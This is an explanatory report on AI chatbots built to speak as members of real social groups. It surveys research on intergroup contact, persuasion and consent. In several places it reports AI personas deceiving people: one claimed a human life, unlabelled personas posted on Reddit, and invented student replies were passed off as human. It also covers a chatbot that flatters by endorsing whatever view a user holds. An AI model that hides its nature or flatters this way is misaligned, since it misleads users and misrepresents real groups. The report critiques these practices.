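# AI Personas of Real Social Groups: Simulated Closeness, Persuasion and Consent

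## What is an AI persona of a social group, and why would anyone build one?

An AI persona is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to speak as a particular kind of person. The personas in this report speak as members of real social groups, such as Republicans, refugees or survivors of assault. In psychology, a person's ingroup is a group they belong to, and an outgroup is a group they see as other. Researchers have built personas of outgroup members mostly to give people conversations they would otherwise never have.

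In one such conversation, an American Democrat playing a policy researcher wrote that traditional values seemed closed-minded and seemed to put others down. The chatbot, instructed to speak as a Republican, replied that family and faith mattered to many in the party and added, "Not everyone in the party is close-minded or dismissive of others." Another participant complained that Republicans were just letting their party take control, and the chatbot answered that some people felt the party had shifted too far in one direction. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) call this kind of conversation synthetic contact, because an AI persona stands in for a real member of the outgroup.

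### How people build a persona

The Republican in that exchange came from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. In fewer than fifty words, the prompt described the model as an American consumer who identified with the Republican Party and instructed it to answer honestly and thoughtfully from that perspective, without formal language. It contained no position on any issue. Anything in the persona's replies about clean energy or family values came from patterns in the text OpenAI used to train the model, GPT-4o.

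Lira Luttges and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's prompt for their later experiments. The old prompt had not stopped the chatbot from claiming a human life. The new one described it as a bot representing a partisan's views and forbade it to pretend to be human or to have a family. The researchers also asked it to put stories before ideology, show humour and curiosity about the other person, and admit where its own side gets things wrong. Most partisans are not so reliably funny, curious and self-critical, so the revised persona is more agreeable than a typical member of its party, even if its opinions are typical.

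A builder can also give the model material from actual group members. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnvoy*, brought together three Chinese students at Japanese universities and asked them to plan how a shared dormitory might handle conflicts between Chinese and Japanese residents. The researchers then put the students' self-introductions, their plans and anonymised transcripts of their discussion into the system prompt. Groups of Japanese students working on the same task could question the persona in Japanese. When a question went beyond the record, the persona had to say first that the members had not discussed the point and that its answer was an inference. The researchers also instructed it not to endorse any proposal from the Japanese students that contradicted the record, because language models tend to agree with their users.

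Other builders give the persona a body. Manfredi and colleagues (2026) planned an experiment in which 70 white university students would talk daily for three days with an AI-powered 3D assistant that appeared as either a Black or a white person. Amina, an avatar that speaks as a refugee, also has a face and a voice. Someone has to decide what a typical member of the group looks and sounds like, which a text-only persona leaves to the reader.

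### The theory that contact reduces prejudice

The case for building personas rests on intergroup contact theory, the theory that interaction between members of different groups tends to reduce prejudice. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes early evidence from American desegregation. White merchant seamen held more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with Black sailors. White women in integrated New York housing projects thought better of their Black neighbours than white women did in Newark projects that housed Black and white tenants in separate buildings.

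Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, gave the theory its classic form in 1954. He expected contact to reduce prejudice under four conditions:

- The groups have equal status in the situation.
- They share common goals.
- They cooperate.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Pettigrew and Tropp pooled 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. More contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the studies, with an average correlation of −0.21 (zero would mean no link, −1 a perfect inverse one). The link was stronger under Allport's conditions, but contact without them also went with lower prejudice. Contact through a chat window might therefore reduce prejudice too, even though it offers little in common goals or institutional backing.

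Pettigrew and Tropp followed this up two years later with *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (2008). They gathered 54 studies that had measured at least one of three mediators, or steps through which contact might work: knowledge about the outgroup, anxiety about dealing with it, and empathy with its members. For each mediator, they estimated how strongly it was associated with contact, and how strongly it was associated with prejudice among people with the same amount of contact. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the overall link between contact and prejudice that runs through that mediator.

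| Mediator | Contact to mediator | Mediator to prejudice | Product | Overall link in those samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +0.22 | −0.078 | −0.017 | −0.30 | about 6% |
| Anxiety | −0.29 | +0.312 | −0.090 | −0.29 | about 31% |
| Empathy | +0.35 | −0.320 | −0.112 | −0.37 | about 30% |

The three overlap, so their shares shouldn't be added up, and most of the data are correlations. Still, the ranking is unfavourable to chatbots, because knowledge, which a language model supplies most easily, accounts for the smallest share. A persona might well lower anxiety, because there is no one to offend. Empathy is harder to assess, since the person whose story arouses it may not exist. Lira Luttges and colleagues suspect that synthetic contact works mainly through information, which would make it a different process from the one Pettigrew and Tropp describe.

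The effect of contact is also less certain than the 2006 figures suggest. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) pointed out that only 5% of the pooled studies were experiments. In the rest, tolerant people may simply have sought out more contact. Paluck and her colleagues found only 27 experiments, old and new, that assigned contact at random and measured outcomes at least a day later, and they concluded that the evidence was still inconclusive.

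Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, was stricter still, counting only experiments whose main outcomes were publicly registered in advance, which makes disappointing results harder to bury. Across 41 of them, with 39,623 participants, he put the average effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). For contact alone, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, about enough to raise the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question from 50% to 54%. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. In one experiment, Norwegian recruits shared rooms with ethnic minority soldiers through an eight-week boot camp, equal in rank and under a common command. They came to think better of immigrants' work ethic but were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live.

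Lowe also found that contact changes attitudes and behaviour toward the people met more than toward their group as a whole. This may be his most troubling result for personas. Players on a mixed-caste cricket team can at least become friends, but a persona offers no outgroup member to befriend, so any good it does has to come from changing attitudes or behaviour toward the wider group.

### Why people avoid the real thing

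Even if contact works, the people who would gain most from it tend to stay away. Pettigrew and Tropp noted that prejudiced people avoid outgroup members. Many others fear being judged or saying the wrong thing, which psychologists call intergroup anxiety. Distance and language keep other groups apart.

Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance. They offered 608 American partisans repeated choices between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a varying number of minutes spent writing about their own death. Participants had to carry out their last choice. On average, they found talking to a human as unwelcome as 9.65 minutes of writing about their death, and talking to an AI persona as unwelcome as 5.06 minutes. These averages exaggerate how most people felt, since the medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. A minority who badly wanted to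 avoid a human account for most of the gap, and they are arguably the people a persona would need to reach.

Some participants did talk to a live opponent, and the researchers found no profanity, name-calling or personal rudeness in any of those conversations. People who had chosen to talk may have been the most likely to behave well, but the dread of such conversations still seems exaggerated.

### From meeting, to text chat, to stand-in

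Psychologists were studying intergroup contact without physical meetings long before language models could hold a conversation. Some asked people to imagine a pleasant encounter with an outgroup member, while others studied whether sympathetic characters in the mass media have a similar effect. The closest precursor to synthetic contact is E-contact, which *Improving intergroup relations in the internet age* (White, Harvey and Abu-Rayya) describes as live online interaction between members of physically separated groups, in a format the organisers have structured beforehand.

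*Emotion expression and intergroup bias reduction between Muslims and Christians* (White, Abu-Rayya and colleagues, 2015) reports an early field experiment with 102 Muslim and 103 Christian high-school students over eight internet sessions. Some combined interfaith information with live chat between Muslims and Christians, while the control group stayed within its own faith. *Improving intergroup relations between catholics and protestants in Northern Ireland via e-contact* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2018) found that attitudes improved on both sides when Catholics and Protestants worked toward a shared goal online without ever meeting. The improvement came through lower anxiety and better expectations of contact. Text probably helps because it gives people time to reconsider a sentence before sending it.

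In Lowe's review, effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation larger in online experiments than in face-to-face ones. But only seven experiments were online, six of them about political opponents, and Lowe could not rule out that participants were giving the answers researchers seemed to want. *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution* reports a different pattern in everyday life, outside structured sessions. In surveys of Black and white Britons and of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, positive face-to-face contact was both more common than any online form and more strongly tied to low prejudice.

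AI was first used in E-contact as a facilitator. In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024) used a conversational agent to facilitate online discussions among 128 Pashtun, Tajik and Hazara participants, but only the human participants expressed views. Hata and colleagues went further and removed the outgroup from the live conversation, arguing that a facilitator cannot supply a shared language and that people remain anxious as long as an outgroup member is there to judge them.

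Hata and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found live online contact more effective than other indirect kinds. The suggested explanation was that participants engage with outgroup members who are real, or whom they believe to be real. A persona that everyone knows is software provides neither a real group member nor the belief in one. If much of the effect depends on that belief, telling people the truth will weaken it, so anyone who wants the largest effect has a reason not to disclose that the persona is software.

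### How researchers measure a change in feeling

Most of the experiments use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Studies differ in their scales and in how widely answers vary, so researchers often convert the result into a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

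In one of the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who had talked with the Republican persona rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, while those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot rated them at 17.0. The standard deviations were 22.3 and 19.8, or about 21 when combined, so *d* is 12.2 divided by 21, or 0.58. That is a medium effect, but 29 is still a cold rating, so an effect of this size can describe a move from strong dislike to somewhat milder dislike.

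The value of *d* also depends on the divisor. When the same researchers measured 500 people before and after a conversation, warmth rose by 4.3 points, which they reported as a *d* of 0.37. They had divided the rise by the spread of individual changes. Dividing by the spread of the starting ratings, which is much wider, would have given about 0.18.

### Who can be wronged

A persona that changes how people feel about refugees or Republicans also affects members of those groups who were never in the conversation. This raises three ethical questions. The first is who may try to change attitudes toward a real group, in which direction, and based on what portrayal. The second is what people must know and agree to before they talk to a persona, and whether the group it portrays must agree to anything. The third is when building empathy becomes covert persuasion, which is an attempt to change someone's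 attitude while hiding the attempt, its purpose or the persuader's identity.

People can know they are talking to an AI without knowing its purpose. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, participants who met the Republican persona were asked to learn how Republicans think about environmental policy, but the researchers' intended outcome was warmth. The researchers who posted on Reddit through AI personas told users neither that the personas were AI nor what they were for.

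An AI persona of a social group can give both the people it persuades and the group it portrays grounds for complaint. It may deceive users about who is speaking, or persuade them by means that bypass their judgement. It may also caricature the group's members, or speak in their name without their permission. Protecting one party does little for the other. A fully informed, consenting user of a Muslim persona can still come away with a false picture of Muslims, and users can still mistake a persona for a real person even if every member of the group would endorse the portrayal.

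The three Chinese students on whom GroupEnvoy's persona was based gave written consent, and two of them later checked its statements against their own views. They cannot speak for all Chinese students in Japan, but the Republican persona was built without anyone's consent.

The group may also lose something when the portrayal is accurate and kind. Hata and colleagues cite laboratory and field evidence that members of non-dominant groups warm to the other side more reliably after being heard than after being asked to take its perspective. When outsiders talk to a persona, no member of the group is present to be heard. Warmth from outsiders also doesn't necessarily serve the group's interests. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, which covers 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups, links more contact to slightly less perceived injustice and slightly less support for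 policies of redress (a correlation of −0.07 in each case). Those links are weak and have other possible explanations, but researchers could not detect them with a feeling thermometer given only to the majority.

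## How does a chatbot make people feel close to it?

If contact works partly through empathy, people probably have to feel some connection with a persona before they feel better about its group. Psychologists have a standard method for creating that connection between strangers, the Fast Friends Procedure, which Arthur Aron and colleagues introduced in 1997. Two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. In an adaptation used in *MATE* (2025), the first question is whom you would most like as a dinner guest, and the ninth is what you would change about your upbringing.

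The procedure relies on self-disclosure, or revealing things about oneself. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to social penetration theory, which holds that relationships grow as people cover more topics in more intimate detail. People also tend to match the intimacy of what they hear. In the research the paper reviews, small talk did not create the same closeness.

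### The Fast Friends experiments

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, January 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 492 university students in Germany. Each participant first exchanged name, age, home and field of study with a partner of the same gender. They then typed answers to eight questions, and after answering each one, they read their partner's answer to it. Some participants got small-talk questions, and others got "deep talk" questions about such things as their most treasured memory or what they value in a friendship.

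Participants never had a live partner. About half read answers that other students had written earlier in a laboratory. The rest read answers from PaLM 2, a Google model that the researchers had asked in one sentence to invent six typical students and reply as each of them. A virtual waiting room and random delays of three to ten seconds made the exchange look live. No reply took account of anything the participant had said, although Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes a person or a chatbot responding to what participants wrote. Any closeness therefore came from what the partner seemed to reveal.

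Participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, one circle for themselves and one for the partner. The circles overlapped more from each picture to the next. Participants chose a picture after the opening facts and again after the eight questions.

In the first experiment, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. The table shows their average closeness on the nine-step scale. The "before" scores are the published final scores minus the published rises.

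| Conversation | Who wrote the replies | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Humans | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
| Small talk | AI | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Deep talk | Humans | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Deep talk | AI | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |

Kleinert and colleagues found that in deep talk, the AI's replies created more closeness than humans' replies, by 0.63 points (a *d* of about 0.36). They had predicted that humans would create more closeness, especially in deep talk. Humans scored higher in small talk, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

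The "before" column gives a reason to doubt the AI's lead. Participants in every group had by then read opening facts from the same set of AI characters, but none had seen a reply that depended on their group. Yet the deep-talk participants who were about to read AI replies already felt 0.37 points closer to their partner than those about to read human ones. More than half of the final gap was therefore present at the start, presumably because of chance in the random assignment. Kleinert and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing only final scores, because the opening facts already affect the first rating, but those facts came from the same source in both groups and so can't explain the difference.

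There is stronger evidence that the AI did about as well as humans. Across both kinds of conversation, closeness rose by 1.16 points with AI replies and 1.10 with human ones, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation. That is still remarkable, given that the AI had a one-sentence prompt and its replies took no account of the participant.

### Why the AI's answers worked

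Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead in deep talk to greater self-disclosure, which they measured with a program that counts references to oneself and words about emotion and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human answers 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, though the score accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. Participants' own answers also scored slightly higher when the partner was an AI (34.8 against 33.3), as one would expect if people match the intimacy of what they read.

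This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares six invented students with six real ones, who surely differed in more than their word counts, and nobody varied self-disclosure on its own. The real students also had reason to be guarded, since they wrote in a room with other participants, one of whom would later read their answers. The researchers had asked them to take no more than 90 seconds per question. Kleinert and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't face the risk of a cold reaction or a betrayal that people take when they confide in someone.

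PaLM 2 was out of date well before the paper appeared, and Kleinert and colleagues suspect that newer models would do better. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with one. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the nearest follow-up, by Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva. In one experiment, 158 Italians chatted with a model that asked either small-talk questions or deeper ones adapted from an exercise for building intimacy between strangers. The researchers also made its replies either warm or factual. Warm replies did most to create closeness. Deep questions helped indirectly, by leading people to reveal more about themselves, which made the chatbot seem more responsive.

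That mechanism cannot explain the German results, because the replies were written in advance and could not respond to what people said. A chatbot may therefore be able to create closeness in two ways, only one of which requires it to claim a personal history. In the other, a persona could ask good questions and reply warmly without mentioning a childhood.

Claiming a past may even backfire if people know they are talking to a machine. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, gave 193 students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that revealed nothing, a little or a lot about its supposed feelings. When the counsellor looked like a machine, intimacy was highest after a little self-disclosure and fell after a lot. When it looked human, ratings generally rose as it disclosed more. An avatar with a human face, such as the refugee Amina, may therefore be able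 to present more of an invented past than a text-only chatbot before people feel less close to it.

### Confidences from a life nobody has lived

When a stranger tells you about the worst year of their life, you usually learn something true about them and see that they trust you. Invented self-disclosure produces the same feeling, even though the story is false and nobody is trusting you. The participants in Germany could respond to the invented students with real memories. Kleinert and colleagues explained the deception by email two weeks after data collection ended, so anyone who took part in the first days of March 2024 believed for more than three months that a fellow student had confided in them.

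Novelists also invent personal confessions, and few people call that fraud. Readers know the narrator is made up, and an honest AI label puts a chatbot's user in a similar position. A fictional refugee can then say "I" just as a novel's narrator does. On this view, the wrong is hiding that the speaker is a machine, and labelled personas are no worse than interactive fiction.

A label does less to protect the group. An invented refugee's story of crossing a border also serves as evidence about refugees, whereas an invented student's treasured memory misleads people about nobody in particular. The user can't tell which parts of the story happened to anyone. A novel can mislead in the same way, but its author can answer for it, while a persona may improvise a different past for each user. Hata and colleagues ask for authenticity, which means that someone can trace the persona's statements to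 the views of real members. A persona that meets this standard can reveal fewer personal details, since it can use only what members chose to share.

### What an AI label does to closeness and persuasion

Kleinert and colleagues' second experiment combined the deep-talk participants from the first with 170 new people who believed their partner was an AI, some of whom were actually reading the human answers. Final closeness averaged 3.72 among people who thought their partner was an AI and 4.17 among those who thought it was human, a *d* of about 0.25. More than half of that gap was present before the deep questions began, when people knew little about their partner beyond the label. People also wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, about 182 words compared with 198.

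Even so, closeness rose by about a point under the AI label. The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages are consistent with that claim, since closeness ended up near 3.7 for both AI and human replies under the AI label. But the researchers' direct test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over humans was inconclusive.

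*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people who feel less close to a partner can be easier to persuade. In experiments Tomaino ran with a colleague, S. Jung, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model instructed to argue against their view. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant. Those who believed it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

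Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it could not really hold an opinion. Arguing makes people more attached to their own view because they come up with reasons for it, so those who don't bother to argue lose that protection against persuasion. In the transcripts, participants with an AI-labelled partner disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

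The AI label lost some or all of its advantage in each of the conditions designed to test this account:

- The researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind.
- They gave participants the goal of persuading their partner.
- They replaced the conversation with a one-way message that participants could not answer.

In his account for general readers, Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to compare them with the modest loss of closeness in the German experiments. The tasks were also very different. Kleinert and colleagues had students trade personal memories with a partner who never disagreed, while Tomaino's participants debated a low-stakes question with an opponent. Neither team asked people to talk with a member of an outgroup.

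Other studies differ on how an AI label affects persuasion. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu that agrees with Tomaino's. People were more receptive to opposing messages they thought an AI had written, because they considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In *AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled* (2026), Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written policy message, and labelling it as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people discuss a dubious belief they held with a model presented as either an AI tool or a human expert, and the label made no significant difference.

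Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that labelling a chatbot as AI made it less persuasive, though they had expected the opposite. They recruited 554 British and American participants who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Those who debated the theory with a labelled AI became about 7 percentage points less confident in it, compared with about 13 points for those who thought the same model was a human. The participants who thought they were debating a human also saw their partner as more neutral, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how much they said they had argued back in their heads.

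Ballot and colleagues' results may conflict with Tomaino's partly because the studies described the supposed human differently. Tomaino's participants thought they were facing another participant, whereas Ballot and colleagues introduced the partner as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, who might well seem more impartial. The topic matters too, since few people care as much about exercise times as about their health. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that the partner was human, so the remaining participants in the human-label group may have been unusually trusting.

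Conversations about political opponents or refugees are probably closer to the vaccine debates than to the exercise ones, because people have more at stake. A persona can also seem open to persuasion. Lira Luttges and colleagues instructed their later chatbot to admit where its own side gets things wrong. By Tomaino's reasoning, that could encourage people to argue with it, which an AI label otherwise discourages.

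Closeness and persuasion have to be measured separately because an honest label can make people feel more distant from a persona and still leave them as open to its views as before, or more so. Anyone who used closeness to gauge influence would then wrongly conclude that the label had protected people. Legal duties to disclose an AI let people know what they are talking to, but don't guarantee that they will resist persuasion more. A loss of closeness also doesn't settle whether a label is worthwhile for the builder, since people are less averse to talking with an AI opponent than with a human one.

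### From one persona to a whole group

Closeness to a persona can reduce prejudice only if it carries over to the group. Hata and colleagues describe two conflicting needs for such a persona, typicality and individuation. People have to see the persona as a typical member of the group for their feelings to spread to other members. Individuation means seeing a particular person instead of a stereotype, and it depends on self-disclosure and personal detail. A Republican persona that confides a great deal about an unusual life may strike a Democrat as a likeable exception, while one that offers only standard Republican opinions is typical but hard to feel close to.

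GroupEnvoy spoke for the three Chinese students in one collective voice, and the Japanese students found it hard to perceive the individuals behind it. In interviews, those who had chatted with it empathised mainly with how the Chinese students judged Japanese people, while those who had read the same material as a plain document empathised more with the Chinese students' experiences.

The characters in the Fast Friends experiments had individual names and biographies, but they were also students of the participant's gender and roughly the same age, so participants were getting to know someone much like themselves. Kleinert and colleagues analysed how close participants felt to that partner, but not how they felt about any group.

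*Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the effect carries over. In two experiments with 1,035 people, chatbots opposed the participants' most polarised political views. Participants' feelings toward other humans became less polarised after talking with receptive chatbots that used active listening than after talking with less receptive ones. The experiments varied the style of the conversation, so it remains unclear whether an invented life story would add anything.

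None of these experiments directly tested whether closeness to a persona carries over into warmth toward the group it represents. A direct test would use an outgroup persona, vary how much it confides and how typical of the group it seems, and measure both closeness to the persona and warmth toward the group. The case for carry-over still relies on research with human partners, and even there Lowe found it was only partial.

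## Does talking to a simulated group member change attitudes toward the real group?

American Democrats feel clearly warmer toward real Republicans right after talking to a simulated one, but most of that warmth is gone within a week. The evidence on ethnic groups is much more limited. Two small experiments with personas of Chinese students found no clear advantage over a written document or a chatbot with no ethnic identity.

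### Five experiments with Democrats and Republicans

The most extensive evidence comes from the five preregistered experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, with 3,960 American partisans in total.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 608, both parties | AI persona or live opponent | As unwelcome as 5.06 (AI) or 9.65 (human) minutes of writing about one's death |
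| Before and after | 500, both parties | The same people before and after ten minutes with a persona | Warmth up 4.3 points |
| Three groups | 679 Democrats | Persona, cats-and-dogs chatbot or Space Invaders | Warmth of 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 (*d* = 0.58 and 0.59) |
| Choice | 1,069, both parties | Persona or cats-and-dogs chatbot | 67% against 61% chose to talk to a real opponent |
| Follow-up | 1,104 Democrats | Persona or cats-and-dogs chatbot | *d* = 0.46 straight away, 0.05 after a week |

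The aversion experiment shows only that people are more willing to talk to a persona than to a live opponent. Every partner represented the other party, so the greater reluctance to talk to humans may partly reflect reluctance to chat live with any stranger. Offering some participants a live partner from their own party would have distinguished this from reluctance to talk to an opponent.

In the before-and-after experiment, participants spent ten minutes finding out how the other party thinks about environmental policy. Democrats' warmth toward Republicans rose by 5.1 points and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats by 3.5. About half the participants grew warmer, and most of the others did not change. Because everyone talked to a persona, the rise could also come from rating the same group twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

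In the three-group experiment, Democrats who had talked to the persona rated Republicans 12 points higher than those who had debated pets with an AI or played Space Invaders. The pet and game groups gave almost identical ratings, so chatting with an AI does not in itself make Democrats like Republicans more. It's less clear that the persona was necessary, because no group read a page about Republican views or asked an ordinary chatbot to explain them, and either might have worked as well.

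The choice experiment used a more heated topic, immigration, and a shorter conversation of five minutes. Afterwards, participants chose between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes of writing about their own death. They then had to do what they had chosen, so the result is harder to dismiss than a rating. The persona's effect was clear among Republicans and uncertain among Democrats, but the difference between the parties could be due to chance.

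A weakness in the control group may account for some of the six-point difference. The pet chatbot was instructed to probe the user's arguments and look for points to dispute, while the persona, under its revised instructions, was to be warm and concede what was reasonable on the other side. Arguing with the pet chatbot may have made people less keen on another conversation.

In the follow-up experiment, the researchers measured Democrats' warmth before a five-minute conversation, straight after it and a week later. Straight after, the persona group was 9.75 points warmer than the pet group. When 924 of the 1,104 participants returned a week later, the difference had shrunk to 1.03 points, which could easily be due to chance.

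Lira Luttges and colleagues found some signs that part of the effect remained. Many participants rated Republicans at or near zero, which makes averages a poor guide, so the researchers also compared participants' ranks. By that measure, about a fifth of the effect remained, and this was unlikely to be due to chance. They also pooled these participants with people they had recontacted from the three-group experiment, for a total of 1,467. In this pooled sample, the effect after a week was a *d* of 0.12, and among the more extreme half it was 0.26.

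The pooled figure is probably too high. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and it does not adjust for people's initial warmth. In the follow-up experiment, adjusting for it cuts the one-week effect from 0.11 to 0.05. The planned test of whether extreme partisans kept more of their warmth was inconclusive.

Even the higher estimate is small and close to the 0.08 standard deviations that Lowe found for contact between real people. Lira Luttges and colleagues compare the 4.3-point rise in their before-and-after experiment to reversing eight years of growing partisan animosity. That comparison is misleading if most of the animosity returns within days, as the follow-up suggests.

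### How an exaggerated persona made beliefs more accurate

A persona that misrepresents its group should leave people with less accurate beliefs about that group. Lira Luttges and colleagues could check this because participants in the before-and-after experiment also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer six statements about green consumption, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible." Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers compared these guesses with how real partisans in the experiment answered for themselves. They also gave the personas the six statements and calculated each persona's position from the probabilities the model assigned to the five possible answers.

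| | About Republicans | About Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Real partisans' average answer | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Other party's average guess before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Persona's answer | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Persona's error | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Average error of individual guesses before the chat | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average error of individual guesses after the chat | 1.05 | 0.54 |

Both personas were more extreme than the people they represented. The simulated Republican expressed less concern for the environment than real Republicans did (*d* = 0.61), and the simulated Democrat expressed more than real Democrats did (*d* = 0.56). Democrats, however, had imagined Republicans as far less concerned than even the simulated Republican was. Lira Luttges and colleagues write that a guide need only be "less wrong than the learner". The simulated Republican met this condition because its position lay between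 Democrats' average guess and the truth, so moving toward it also moved Democrats toward the truth.

Many Republicans could still learn something from the persona, even though their average guess about Democrats was closer to the truth than the persona was. Some Republicans guessed much too high and others much too low, and those errors partly cancel out in the average. Individual guesses missed by 0.70 points on average, compared with the persona's 0.43.

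By the same reasoning, a persona this extreme could mislead the minority of people who already know the group well, even though accuracy improved on average. For example, Democrats with many Republican friends might talk to it and then underestimate how much Republicans care about the environment.

The evidence for the gain is also weaker than the evidence for the warmth results, because the gain had no comparison group. The "real" position is what an online sample reported about its own habits, and people may describe their habits as greener than they are. The choice and follow-up experiments used a newer model, GPT-5.2-mini, with the revised instructions, so those personas may have been more or less extreme than the ones in the table.

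### Whether information did more than warmth

Lira Luttges and colleagues claim that information matters more than kindness in synthetic contact. To examine this, they had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 on how far the chatbot contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented, how specific it was, how empathetic it was, and how friendly it was. The first two ratings concerned information and the last two kindness.

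Personas scored 2.83 on contradicting stereotypes, and pet chatbots scored 1.33. This was by far the largest difference, but it was almost inevitable because the scoring rules gave the lowest score to any chatbot that represented no social group, whatever it said. The pet chatbots scored slightly higher than the personas on specificity.

The most useful result comes from the three-group experiment. The model rated the pet chatbot as slightly more empathic than the persona and about as friendly, yet only the persona made Democrats warmer toward Republicans, so pleasant treatment by a chatbot isn't enough to produce that change. In the choice and follow-up experiments, the personas were more empathic and friendlier than the pet chatbots, as expected from their revised instructions, so those experiments can't separate the effect of information from the effect of the chatbot's warmth.

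The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as a stereotype. Another way to check the claim is to compare people who all talked to a persona. In the before-and-after experiment, participants who found the persona more informative warmed more to the real group. Those who found it more empathic may have too, but the two links were too similar for the researchers to say that either was stronger.

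Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans showed no such link, but their warmth still rose by 3.5 points. Unless that rise came from the way the experiment measured warmth, something other than corrected beliefs must have caused it. An experiment that varied a persona's information and its friendliness separately could show what caused the rise.

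Lira Luttges and colleagues make the bolder argument that an AI partner makes disagreement productive because people don't fear its judgement. They base this on comparing their results with an experiment by Santoro and Broockman, in which political opponents became less hostile after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after debating their disagreements. But the persona experiments asked people to learn what the other side thinks, which is gentler than debating it. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment closer to debate, in which people argued for or against their own political views. Overall, talking with an AI partner did not reduce partisan feeling significantly more than a task without AI.

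### When the persona holds an unexpected opinion

Most Democrats expect a Republican to disagree with them, so it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the party or to the disagreement. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) varied party and disagreement separately. In the study, 1,983 American adults each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

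The main outcome was the warmth gap, or how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The table compares each group's gap afterwards with that of people who talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them, because Americans have this kind of political conversation most often.

| Chatbot | Warmth gap | Main reason for the change | Satisfaction with the chat (1–5) |
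|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Cooler toward own party | −0.80 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | Warmer toward other party | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | Warmer toward other party | −0.71 |

The agreeing opponent raised warmth toward the other party the most, by 4.3 points. The disagreeing opponent, which is closest to what people would expect to meet, raised it by 2.3. But its effect on the warmth gap disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that part of the apparent benefit came from the chatbot's politeness. The disagreeing ally narrowed the gap mostly by making people like their own party less, which lowers measured polarisation without making people much warmer toward the other side.

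A simulated opponent that always agrees can also mislead participants about the other party. The chatbot endorsed whatever position the participant had written, even if few people in that party held it. Afterwards, participants placed the other party 11.3 points closer to themselves on a 100-point scale. On some issues this shift must have made their beliefs less accurate, whereas in the experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, beliefs moved toward what real partisans said about themselves. A builder who cared only about warmth would have a reason to choose the more flattering and less honest persona.

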